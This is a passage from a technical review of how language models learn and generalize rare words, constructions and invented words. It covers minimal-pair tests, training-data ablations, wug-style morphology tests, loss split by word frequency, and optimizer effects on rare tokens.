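This measure fell from 4.33 in the original BLiMP to 2.59 in the common-word group and 0.25 in the very rare group. Accuracy fell only 3.7 points, from 79.7% to 77.5% and then 76.0%, even though nearly all the familiar combinations were gone. Models therefore can't be relying mainly on memorized word pairs to pass these tests.

The test is weaker evidence about particular patterns. Within a frequency group, familiar combinations had a small effect on average across all patterns, but they could matter more where the choice of verb decides the answer. The measure also can vary only a little among very rare words, because most of their combinations never occur in the corpus, though some may be fairly frequent in a model's much larger training text.

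### How word swapping imitated a frequency effect

The March version of the test put new words into BLiMP's finished sentences. For all four models, most of the drop in accuracy came from the swap itself rather than from the new words' rarity.

| Base model | Original BLiMP | Common new words | Very rare new words | Total fall | Share of the fall at the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 72.5% | 70.8% | 8.9 | 81% |
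| Llama 3.2 1B | 80.4% | 73.8% | 71.9% | 8.5 | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.6% | 72.7% | 70.5% | 9.1 | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.8% | 75.3% | 74.9% | 6.9 | 94% |

Without the common new words as a control, the whole loss of 7 to 9 points would have looked like an effect of frequency. Among the swapped sentences, the correlation between word frequency and the margin was below 0.015 in every model. White and Arase warned against attributing the whole gap to frequency, since a swap can also make a sentence implausible or pair a verb with a noun that doesn't suit it.

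Generating new sentences from the templates reduced this problem unevenly. In the September version, Llama 3.1 70B lost 4.2 points between the original BLiMP and the common-word group, three times as much as it then lost to rarity. Gemma 4 31B lost nothing at that step. The losses came mainly from a few patterns, and scores on most of those didn't fall much as words became rarer. The exception is one of the two patterns that contrast "tedious" with "supposed". Scored by sentence probability, it lost 24 points when White and Arase regenerated the sentences and another 24 from common to very rare words. In this pattern, a correct sentence such as "All girls are tedious to treasure" is compared with one that contains the very familiar phrase "supposed to". Few rare adjectives like "supposed" are available, so the second loss isn't purely an effect of rarity either.

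A flawed pipeline can hide a real effect of word frequency as well as create a false one. On patterns that depend on which objects a verb takes, average accuracy with common words was 63.8% in the March version and 74.8% in the September version. The two versions tested mostly different models, but some of the gap probably comes from swapped pairs with no clear right answer. Models can only guess on those pairs, so the March figures may understate how much rare verbs lower accuracy.

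## Rare constructions and invented words

A sentence pattern can be rare even when all its words are common. In "a beautiful five days in Texas", every word is common, but English normally puts the number before the adjective and doesn't allow "a" with a plural noun. Linguists call a pattern with its own form and meaning a construction. To count how often a construction occurs, researchers have to search for the whole pattern rather than its individual words.

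An invented word is the extreme case of a rare word because it never occurs in the training text. A model that pluralizes it correctly can't have memorized that plural, though it may have memorized the plurals of similar words.

### Removing a construction from the training text

A model might accept "a beautiful five days" because it memorized a few such phrases, or because it learned from more common phrases such as "a few days". To find out which, researchers delete every example of this construction from a training text, train a model from scratch on the rest, and compare it with a model trained on the full text. If the model trained without the examples still accepts the construction, it must have learned it from other sentences.

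Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, did this with the 100-million-word BabyLM text. They found 2,448 examples of the construction, in about 0.02% of utterances. They replaced the sentences they deleted with other BabyLM sentences, so that every model trained on the same amount of text.

Their test has 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that don't occur in the training text. A model passes an item if it scores the good phrase above all four damaged versions. One damaged version swaps the adjective and the number, and the others leave out the article, the adjective or the number. Because the versions differ in length and vocabulary, Misra and Mahowald adjusted the log probability for both:

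score = [log P(phrase, given the words before it) − log P(phrase, from token frequencies alone)] / number of tokens

As a further control, they replaced the real examples with a word order that English doesn't allow.

| Examples in the training text | Phrase tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "a beautiful five days" | "a beautiful five days" | about 70% |
| None | "a beautiful five days" | 47% |
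| "five beautiful a days" | "a beautiful five days" | about 43% |
| "five beautiful a days" | "five beautiful a days" | 37% |

The models learned the real construction without seeing any examples of it, and they learned it better than they learned the scrambled one from more than two thousand examples. Evidently, the rest of English helps models learn the real word order but not the scrambled one. Simple models based on sequences of two or four words scored 0%, so counts of short word sequences can't explain the result.

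Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin flips, but all four involve the same good phrase. If the five scores fell in random order, the good phrase would rank first one time in five, so 20% is a better baseline. The 47% is well above 20% too.

A search program can also miss examples, though the researchers' program caught 17 of 18 in a hand-checked sample. To test whether missed examples left in the text could matter, the researchers trained models on text in which 300 of the examples had a scrambled order, and the results hardly changed.

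### Which relatives matter

Misra and Mahowald then removed possible relatives along with the construction itself.

| Also removed or reduced | Example | Utterances affected | Effect on the construction's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" with adjective, number and noun | the usual forty dollars fine | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "A few", "a dozen" and similar | a few plums | 55,373 | Large |
| The same, plus other plural measures treated as singular | 6 months is a long time | 62,744 | Large |
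| Surplus of adjectives over numbers after "a" or "an" | (various) | 571,874 | Large |
| Random sentences | (various) | 571,874 | Smaller than the three large effects |

Removing the plural measures made unseen examples of the construction 36.5% less likely on average. These sentences treat a quantity such as "six months" as one thing, just as "a beautiful five days" does.

The effect of adjectives after "a" is less impressive. Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do, so a model could prefer "a beautiful five" to "a five beautiful" without any grasp of measures. Balancing these frequencies also hurt the four-word sequence model, whereas most of the other removals didn't. Some of the transfer therefore comes from grammar that the constructions share, and some from which words tend to follow which.

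The variety of the direct examples also mattered. Misra and Mahowald split the 2,448 examples in half by how many different words filled the slots. Models trained on the more varied half gave higher scores to new phrases, except when the researchers varied only the numbers. So the models learned more than phrases to repeat, even from the direct examples.

### "Let alone": form without meaning

A language model can accept a construction without understanding it. *Unpacking Let Alone* (Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) tests both acceptance and understanding of "let alone", which occurs fewer than 300 times in the same BabyLM text. For example, "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone the red crate" implies that the red crate is heavier.

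The tests of form make a change that is acceptable with "and" but not with "let alone". One removes the negation ("I could lift the blue crate let alone the red crate"). Another joins two full clauses ("let alone I couldn't lift the red crate"), and a third moves the phrase to the front ("It is the blue crate let alone the red crate that I couldn't lift"). A model passes if the change lowers its score for the "let alone" sentence more than for the "and" sentence, in both orders of the colors. A model that guessed would pass 25% of the time.

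The test checks meaning by adding a second sentence that says which crate is heavier, and the model should prefer the version that fits. Scivetti and colleagues trained two models on the full text and two on each of five reduced versions of it.

| Removed from training | Sentences removed | Negation | Full clauses | Fronting | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 98.6% | 88.1% | 96.5% | 4.9% |
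| "Let alone", "much less", "never mind", "not to mention" | 2,312 | 91.9% | 97.6% | 93.7% | 9.3% |
| The same, plus "more than" and "less than" | about 70,000 | 84.9% | 92.1% | 88.9% | 11.2% |
| Every "let" | about 165,000 | 71.8% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| Every "alone" | about 16,000 | 85.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| Every "let" and every "alone" | about 180,000 | 62.9% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 6.4% |

The models trained on the full text did well on form but failed on meaning. The BabyLM results on rare words showed a similar but less sharp split between grammar and word meaning. GPT-4.1, a large OpenAI model, scored 94% on meaning, so the items are solvable. But it answered multiple-choice questions, while the small models were scored on sentence probabilities, so the gap between GPT-4.1 and the small models reflects a difference in method as well as size.

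A slight preference for one color after "let alone" could explain why the meaning score of 4.9% looks worse than guessing. A model with that preference would pass in one color order and fail in the other, and the item would count as wrong. Scivetti and colleagues report that the models barely preferred either follow-up sentence, which fits a lack of knowledge better than having the scale backwards.

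The high scores on form are also weaker evidence than they appear. Models that had never seen "let" or "alone" still scored 62.9% on negation, so they could solve part of that test without knowing the construction. Scivetti and colleagues suspect this is because "and" is slightly less natural after a negative. When they removed "let alone" and its closest relatives, the models also became more likely to penalize the acceptable sentence "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone you the red crate". The score on that control rose from 37.5% to 58.1%, when it should have stayed near 25%. The rise from 88.1% to 97.6% on full clauses may therefore come from a general tendency to penalize anything long after "let alone".

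Scivetti and colleagues take the collapse in scores after removing "let" or "alone" as a sign that the models build the construction partly from its two words. They may be right, but scores of 0% are far below chance. A model that has never trained on a word has no useful representation of it, so the word may bias every comparison in the same direction.

### Finding the relatives without guessing

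Misra and Mahowald had to guess which sentences might help. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, let a calculation choose them. An influence function estimates how a model's error on a set of test pairs would change if it had trained without sentence i:

change in error ≈ (1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

N is the number of training sentences. The vector gᵢ describes how the loss on sentence i changes with each of the model's parameters, and q does the same for the error on the test pairs. H adjusts for the curvature of the overall training loss. If gᵢ and q point the same way, training on sentence i also reduces the error on the test pairs.

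For each of 15 grammatical patterns from BLiMP, the researchers set aside sentences that contained the pattern. They then removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences (about 2.5% of a Wikipedia text) and retrained the model. Accuracy on new pairs fell by a median of about 12 points more than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The influential sentences shared some of the pattern's structure a median of 4.7 times as often as random ones, but only slightly more of its vocabulary.

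This supports transfer through structure, with two reservations. First, some filters removed a pattern only when it contained BLiMP's own words, so "those products" counted as indirect evidence for "this sketch", though it is the same construction with another noun. Second, the largest drops came mostly on patterns the models had barely learned, where accuracy may depend on quirks of BLiMP's templates.

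There is also contrary evidence, from an experiment that added sentences instead of removing them. *Under the Influence* (2026) put invented words into the training text, either in the pattern to be tested later, such as an invented name followed by "loves herself", or in sentences that supported it only indirectly. The models learned from the direct sentences but not from the indirect ones. This may be compatible with the result from removing sentences. Thousands of sentences about other words can show where English allows "a" before a quantity, but they can't show which pronoun suits a new name, because that is a fact about one word.

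### Telling transfer from memory

The decisive experiment trains four models: one on the full text, one without the direct examples, one without the related patterns, and one without either. Removing only the related patterns should make no difference if the model relies entirely on memory of a few examples, and removing only the direct examples should make no difference if it relies entirely on transfer from the related patterns.

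Misra and Mahowald trained models on all four kinds of text and found that neither explanation was sufficient alone. Removing the examples lowered accuracy by about 23 points. Removing the relatives lowered scores sharply when the text had no examples, and less when it did. Relatives seem to give a model most of what it needs to start accepting a construction, and a few thousand examples then supply much of the rest.

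*Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) points out that most such studies test what helps a model extend a pattern, and few test what stops it from extending the pattern too far. Misra and Mahowald have some evidence on what stops it. People reject "a blue five pencils", and the models also gave such phrases lower scores, even after training without the construction.

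### The wug test

Retraining the largest models is too expensive, but testing them on invented words can also rule out that they remember the test item. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a drawing of a creature called a "wug", then a drawing of two, and asked them to complete "Now there are two ___." A child who answers "wugs" has learned something general about English plurals.

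Early chat models inflected invented words imperfectly. In a 2023 test in English, German, Tamil and Turkish, ChatGPT-3.5 never matched the best human annotator. Newer models did better in a 2025 study by Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*. They gave 30 invented nouns in each of four languages to 40 native speakers per language and to six models. Four of the models got every Spanish plural right, while people got 95.7% right. In English, people scored 84.8% and the models did significantly better. Overall, the models other than BERT, an older model that failed almost everywhere, did not differ significantly from people.

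The older finding no longer holds for simple plurals, at least in languages with plenty of text. The models did worst in Catalan, and the researchers argue that a language's number of speakers matters more than its complexity. Four languages are too few to settle that, and speaker numbers only approximate the amount of training text.

The test also can't show how the models succeed. Pantelidou and colleagues made their words by changing the first consonant of real ones, as in "rospital" and "capkin", so a model could give the same answer by applying a rule for plurals or by copying the ending of "hospitals".

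### Rules or stored examples

*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) uses English nouns formed from adjectives with "-ity" or "-ness" to separate rules from analogies, because the two give different results there. Adjectives in "-able" mostly take "-ity" (availability) and those in "-ish" take "-ness" (selfishness), but those in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either.

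The researchers tested GPT-J, an open model whose training text is public, on 50 invented adjectives of each kind. They also fitted two simpler programs to the nouns in that text. The rule program finds the most reliable rule that fits a new adjective. The analogy program stores every known adjective and adds up the new word's similarity to those with "-ity" nouns and, separately, to those with "-ness" nouns. Each program had two versions, one that counted every word type once and one that counted every occurrence.

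For the invented adjective "pepulative", the rule program predicted the noun ending "-ity", because adjectives in "-tive" usually take it. The analogy program also predicted "-ity" when it counted each distinct word once. When it counted every occurrence of a word, it predicted "-ness", because "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26. GPT-J also predicted "-ness". The table shows how often each program's predictions matched GPT-J's.

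| Adjective ending | Rules, by type | Rules, by occurrence | Analogy, by type | Analogy, by occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

Analogy by occurrence fits the two variable endings best, by a small margin. For "-ive", its lead over rules by occurrence isn't statistically significant. A match of about 70% also leaves a lot unexplained when there are only two possible answers.

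Hofmann and colleagues' second argument uses real words. For all ten adjective endings they examined, GPT-J preferred the correct noun more strongly when that noun occurred over 100 times in the training text than when it occurred at most 10 times. If a rule produced every noun in "-ishness", for example, the strength of that preference shouldn't depend on how often the noun occurred. They conclude that GPT-J handles none of the endings by rule.

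That conclusion is too strong. The frequency effect shows that GPT-J stores nouns it has seen, but a model could store "selfishness" and still apply a rule to "friquish", which it has never seen. The results for invented adjectives are better evidence, but for regular endings they fit both accounts equally well.

Experiments on a model's internals can test more directly whether it uses a rule. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) examines the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the next word's first sound. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and its information about that sound lies along a single direction in the vector space. When the researchers made artificial tokens that differed only along this direction, the models' choice of article changed accordingly. Similarity to particular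 stored words can't easily explain this result, so a model may use something like a rule where English is regular and rely on stored examples where it isn't.

People seem to generalize differently in the variable cases. Hofmann and colleagues asked 22 English speakers about the same invented adjectives, and the analogy program matched their answers best when it counted types, so a person apparently treats "manipulativeness" as one example even after meeting it a thousand times. GPT-4 agreed with the majority on only 44% of the "-ive" words and 40% of the "-ous" words, less often than GPT-J did. Each figure is based on 50 words and has a standard error of about 7 points, so this is weak evidence that larger models are less like people.

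Later studies have found other differences between people and models. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people extended a new pattern from active to passive sentences, while models consistently did worse on the passives. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) reports that small models learned an irregular pattern in Spanish verbs but didn't extend it to invented verbs as Spanish speakers do.

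Analogy isn't always enough for people either. Someone who knows about counterfeit purses and fake watches can infer that a counterfeit scarf is a scarf. But *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) found that such comparisons couldn't account for all the judgments people make about new phrases.

### Languages with richer inflection

English has so few word forms that a model can memorize most of them. That is impossible in Arabic, Greek, Turkish or Finnish, where one verb may have a hundred forms or more. *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on invented roots in Turkish and Finnish. The Turkish ones kept the last vowel and consonant of a real root, so they took the same endings. Even the strongest models of the time had trouble with the invented roots.

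*Morphemes Without Borders* (Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues, 2026) shows that this isn't true of every model or task. Arabic builds words by fitting a root of three consonants into a pattern. For example, the root k-t-b, which relates to writing, gives "maktub" (written). The researchers gave seven models a root, a pattern and one worked example.

| Model | Real roots | Invented roots |
|---|---|---|
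| GPT-4o | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 94.6% | 92.0% |
| ALLaM | 66.9% | 20.0% |
| Fanar | 56.9% | 52.0% |
| Cohere | 43.9% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3 | 43.1% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 | 26.2% | 10.0% |

Of two models built for Arabic, ALLaM leads Fanar by 10 points on real roots, but Fanar leads by 32 on invented ones. ALLaM sometimes replaced the invented word with a real one that looked similar. When the instructions were in Arabic, its score rose to 80.8% on real roots and fell to 15.0% on invented ones, as would be expected if it were mostly retrieving memorized words. GPT-4o showed no such gap. Because the instructions state the pattern, the test measures whether a model can follow a rule, not whether it can identify when the rule applies.

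A harder Arabic test gives the model only the dictionary form and a list of grammatical features. In *YallaMorph*, Reda, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on more than 600,000 such items. It was right on 79.5% of forms that occur between one million and ten million times in a reference count, 65.5% of those that occur one to ten times, and 52.3% of those that never occur. Reda and colleagues attribute the decline largely to memorization.

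Other results in the same study are evidence against that. Many errors involved only the short-vowel marks that Arabic writers usually omit. When those marks are ignored, GPT-5.4 correctly produced 71.1% of the forms that never occur in the count, which it probably hadn't memorized. The frequency of the dictionary word made little difference. On forms without attached pronouns or prepositions, accuracy was 59.2% for common words and 55.1% for the rarest. The model has trouble with rare forms, including those of common words, and these forms are often more complicated too.

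GPT-5.4 did worst when the correct answer was that no form exists, recognizing only 12.5% of these cases. The Arabic word for "office", for example, has no feminine form, and adding the feminine ending produces the word for "library". Memory alone wouldn't lead a model to produce a form it had never seen, so GPT-5.4 seems more likely to be applying a rule too widely.

Multiple-choice tests can also hide such differences. *MORFES* (Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2026) tested Greek inflection on 500 mostly uncommon words, first with four forms to choose from and then with none. Krikri, a model built for Greek, and Qwen3.6-27B picked the right form almost equally often, at 81.6% and 81.8%, but when they had to write the forms themselves, Krikri got 30.2% of the items completely right and Qwen got 63.0%. The researchers work for a company whose own model came first, but that doesn't affect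 the comparison between these two. MORFES has almost no common words, so it can't show whether the two models would be closer on those.

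## Prediction loss split by word frequency

Tests that use minimal pairs or invented words need specially built items. Researchers can instead run a model on ordinary text, record its loss on every word, and average the losses separately for common and rare words. This covers all the words people write, but the results are harder to interpret because even a perfect reader couldn't predict most rare words.

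### Dividing the average

Suppose group i contains a share wᵢ of the word occurrences in a text, and a model's average loss on them is Lᵢ. The overall average loss is

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + …

so group i contributes the share wᵢLᵢ / L of the total. The gap between two models divides in the same way:

share of the gap from group i = wᵢ × (gap in Lᵢ) / (gap in L)

The losses below are in nats (natural-log units), so a loss one nat higher means a probability about 2.7 times lower. If a tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the word's loss is the sum of the losses on its pieces.

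A comparison of two models' losses by word frequency depends heavily on where the frequency groups begin and end. Suppose a text contains nine distinct words, which occur 40, 20, 20, 10, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 times, for a total of 120 occurrences. Models A and B both have a loss of 2 nats on the most common word, 4 on the next two and 6 on the three after that. On the three rarest words, A has a loss of 8 and B a loss of 10.

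| Grouping | Group | Types | Occurrences | Loss, model A | Loss, model B | Share of A's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal occurrences | Common | 1 | 40 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 16% |
| | Middle | 2 | 40 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 32% |
| | Rare | 6 | 40 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 52% |
| Equal types | Common | 3 | 80 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 48% |
| | Middle | 3 | 28 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 33% |
| | Rare | 3 | 12 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 19% |

The models' overall average losses are 4.2 and 4.4 nats, and rare words account for the whole gap under either grouping. But under one grouping, rare words make up 52% of model A's loss and the models differ on them by 0.6 nats, while under the other, they make up 19% and the models differ by 2.0 nats.

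Groups with equal total occurrences all have plenty of data and the same weight in the average, but the rare group includes many words that aren't very rare. Words that occur fewer than ten times per million make up only 10% of the Brown corpus, so about 70% of its rarest third would be more common words. Groups with equal numbers of distinct words isolate the rare words better, but the rare group has fewer occurrences, so its average is noisier.

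A researcher can also skip the frequency groups and average the loss over word types, counting each type equally. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) did this with token types to study weight decay, a training setting that keeps a model's parameters small. Stronger weight decay barely raised the ordinary average loss of OpenELM, a 270-million-parameter model from Apple, on film reviews. It sharply raised the average that counts each token type equally, because it mostly worsened the predictions of rare tokens.

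*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) divides the loss by how highly the model ranked the correct token, rather than by word frequency. Because the predictions in each group change from one model to the next, this split is better for studying one model's errors than for comparing two models on rare words.

### An artificial language with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so a high loss on a rare sentence could mean that the model is wrong or that the sentence is hard to predict. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by using an artificial language. They trained a medium-sized GPT-2 from scratch on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated its output as the language. Since GPT-2 assigns an exact probability to every sequence, they knew the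 true probability of each one.

They then trained new models on a million generated sequences and tested them on 500,000 others. For each test sequence they computed

error = log P(sequence, new model) − log P(sequence, true)

A negative error means that the new model gives the sequence too little probability. The errors were mostly negative, and they grew as the sequences became rarer.

The first of these results was inevitable. No model can fit a language better than the language's true probabilities do, so the error can't be positive when averaged over sequences drawn from the language. The error's growth with rarity is more informative, though some of it may come from length, since longer sequences tend to be less probable and errors add up over their tokens.

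The medium-sized GPT-2's error on its training sequences disappeared after about five passes at every level of rarity, but its error on new sequences remained. When LeBrun and colleagues supplied fresh sequences until the models had seen 30 million, the error shrank and then leveled off. It was still larger for rare sequences than for common ones.

The model spread some of the probability that belonged to rare but well-formed text over nonsense, rather than over common sequences. When the researchers damaged the test sequences with up to 30 random edits each, such as swapping or deleting tokens, the model gave the heavily damaged sequences too much probability.

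This was a fairly easy test, because the new GPT-2 models had the same design as the one that defined the language. But generated text probably has less structure than human writing, and the researchers caution that this could affect the results. Rare sequences also differ from rare words, because most long sentences are extremely improbable even when every word in them is common.

### A small class of tokens behind a gap between architectures

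In 2023, several new architectures seemed to be approaching transformers' average loss. Attention lets a transformer use information directly from any earlier token. The newer designs used gated convolutions, which combine earlier tokens through largely fixed filters and need less compute on long texts. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models of both kinds, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, to identify which tokens accounted for the remaining gap in loss.

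They separated out tokens that completed a two-token pair seen earlier in the same passage but at most 1,250 times in training. If an article introduces someone called Ada Thornbury, a model can copy "Thornbury" the next time "Ada" appears. These tokens made up 6.4% of the text. The table gives perplexities for the smaller models.

| Model | Parameters | All tokens | Repeated rare pairs | Other tokens |
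|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 125 million | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Hyena | 158 million | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |
| RWKV | 169 million | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 |
| H3 | 168 million | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 |

H3's loss was 1.14 nats higher than attention's on the repeated rare pairs and 0.01 nats higher on all other tokens. Hyena and RWKV did slightly better than attention on those other tokens. Arora and colleagues attributed an average of 82% of the gap between attention and the other models to the repeated pairs. An attention model with 70 million parameters outperformed a Hyena model 20 times its size on these pairs.

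Here, models with similar average losses differed greatly on a small class of rare word pairs. Rarity alone didn't cause the gap, since it appeared only when the pair had occurred earlier in the passage. The convolution models were worse at copying from context, and pairs that are rare in training expose this because a model can't rely on having memorized them. A narrow fix, adding a form of attention that depends on the input, closed 97.4% of the gap.

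### Larger vocabularies help common words and hurt rare ones

*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Chung and Kim, 2025) provides the main evidence against worrying about rare words. Developers have moved toward tokenizers with larger vocabularies, which improve average loss and benchmark scores. To find out why, Chung and Kim trained models on educational web pages, varying only the vocabulary size, from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. They compared loss on the 2,500 most common words, which make up 74% of that text, with loss on the 20,000 rarest. The parameter counts exclude the token vectors.

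| Model and training sample | Vocabulary | Common words | Rarest words | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million parameters, 10 billion tokens | 24,000 | 4.07 | 11.18 | 3.18 |
| | 196,000 | 3.98 | 13.40 | 3.14 |
| 85 million parameters, 30 billion tokens | 24,000 | 3.85 | 10.20 | 2.99 |
| | 196,000 | 3.74 | 11.79 | 2.94 |
| 450 million parameters, 10 billion tokens | 24,000 | 3.77 | 9.69 | 2.99 |
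| | 196,000 | 3.68 | 12.76 | 2.89 |

In the first pair of rows, the loss on the rarest words rose by 2.2 nats, so their typical probability fell to about a ninth of its earlier value. The average loss still fell, because a drop of 0.1 nats on common words outweighed this rise. Even the smallest vocabulary already gave nearly every common word its own token, so most of the added tokens were for rarer words. When a rare word has its own token, the model must learn it from its few occurrences instead of from familiar pieces. The whole-word model had the same difficulty with hapaxes on *LongTail-Swap*.

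The 2,500 common words account for about 75% of the total loss, slightly more than their 74% share of the text, so their average loss per occurrence must be close to the overall 3.2 nats. The table's higher figure of 4.07 makes sense only if it counts each of the 2,500 words equally, regardless of how often each occurs. Common words account for most of the loss mostly because they make up most of the text. Whether they do also depends on the cutoff for "common". *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) describes most training samples as coming from infrequent words.

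The same common words make up 72% to 78% of the text of four popular benchmarks, and Chung and Kim argue that this is why lower loss on them raises benchmark scores. Increasing the vocabulary from 24,000 to 49,000 tokens raised average accuracy on the four from 54.7% to 55.4%. This is good evidence that a developer can neglect very rare words and still do well on such benchmarks, but weaker evidence that the answers depend mainly on common words, since a question about minerals may consist mostly of common words and still require knowing "feldspar". Benchmarks made mostly of common words also can't show much of the damage to predictions of rare ones. Chung and Kim note that in earlier work on machine translation, more uneven token frequencies lowered scores instead, possibly because the scoring penalizes every missing word.

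Larger models also improved mainly on common words. Chung and Kim compared the 2,500 most common entries in a list of web words with the 10,000 rarest, which each occur about once in 100 million words.

| Model family | Size | Common words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1 billion | 3.01 | 4.99 |
| | 7 billion | 2.55 | 4.93 |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 2.60 | 4.27 |
| | 7 billion | 2.20 | 4.19 |

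The larger model improved by 0.40 to 0.46 nats on common words and only 0.06 to 0.08 on rare ones. These figures don't show whether a larger model is better at recalling rare facts when asked, because that is a different task from predicting rare words in running text.

### Sudden steps beneath a smooth average

As training goes on, average loss falls along a smooth curve that flattens out. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found a very different pattern in single tokens. They followed the loss at individual positions in a fixed test text, so the word "oryx" in one sentence and "oryx" in another had separate curves. A typical curve stayed level, dropped within a short stretch of training, and leveled off again. They fitted each one with an S-shaped function:

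loss at step t ≈ final loss + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its steepness and τ is the time of its midpoint. The main run used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. In all, the team made more than 110 runs with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters.

The average looks smooth because the drops happen at different times. The median drop was about 0.8 nats, so in a test text of a million tokens, one drop lowers the average by less than a millionth of a nat. The drops had similar shapes, but their timing varied widely, with many early and progressively fewer later. When the researchers gave every token the same average shape and kept only the measured times, they still reproduced how fast the overall loss fell. For four small models with 19 million parameters each, this reconstruction explained 95.5%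 to 98.8% of the variation.

On average, loss dropped later for rarer tokens, tokens that required longer context, and tokens in computer code. These properties may overlap, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of rarity. An S-shaped fit also assumes one main drop, and it would give a drop time even for a noisy curve without one. The raw curves are better evidence, since loss on the same token dropped at about the same time in three runs with different random starting points.

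Chung and Kim found that larger models improved mostly on common words. This is compatible with rare tokens being learned late, because the two findings rest on different classifications. When a common word is hard to predict in a particular sentence, Wang, Yang and colleagues count that position as learned late, while Chung and Kim count it with the common words.

A gap in tail loss between two models may thus partly reflect timing. If only one model has passed the drop in loss for a rare token, their losses on that token will differ widely, though a little more training might close the gap. The timing can also change with the training data. The team trained a 290-million-parameter model further on a mix with more samples containing tokens whose loss was about to drop, and its loss on the test text fell 11% faster.

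### Training methods and rare tokens

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. The simplest, gradient descent, makes each change proportional to its estimated effect on the error. Most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW, which also divide each parameter's change by a running average of the recent size of that change. Kunstner and colleagues showed that gradient descent learns infrequent words slowly and that Adam is much less affected.

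*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) explains how Adam can still settle on too low a probability for a rare token. Training lowers the token's probability slightly each time it doesn't appear and raises it much more when it does. Under gradient descent, these changes balance when the probability equals the token's true frequency. Adam divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. The token's appearance makes this average larger, which reduces the increase in probability. The average then shrinks during the long wait for the next appearance, so the small decreases get larger.

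For a simplified version of Adam and a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar derived the final result:

learned probability / true frequency ≈ κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1)), where κ = (steps between appearances) × (1 − β₂)

β₂ sets how slowly the running average forgets. The ratio is 77% when κ is 1, 22% when it is 5 and 3% when it is 10. When appearances are random and far apart, the bias is even larger.

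Kar also trained a small language model on text from a known random process, so the true probabilities were again available. The vocabulary had 4,096 tokens, half of which never occurred. Tokens count as rare if they were expected less than once in 20 training steps. Excess loss is the model's loss minus that of a perfect model.

| Optimizer | Learned probability of rare tokens, relative to their frequency | Excess loss (nats) |
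|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 80% | 0.094 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.95 | 7% | 0.228 |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | 94% | 0.159 |
| AMSGrad, β₂ = 0.95 | 87% | 0.124 |

AMSGrad is a version of Adam that divides by the largest average so far, so the divisor can't shrink between a token's appearances. Changing β₂ almost removed Adam's bias against rare tokens, but Adam's excess loss remained well above that of gradient descent. Much of the difference in fit must therefore have another cause.

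The effect is probably small for large models, because each training step covers far more text. With a million tokens per step and β₂ at 0.95, κ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than one in 20 million. The effect could extend to much more of the vocabulary when a model is fine-tuned in small batches.

*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared Adam with Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts whole tables of parameters at once. The correction to each table combines corrections for many facts, and those for frequent facts are larger. Muon splits the combined correction into independent directions and makes them all the same size, so a rare fact can get as large an adjustment as a common one.

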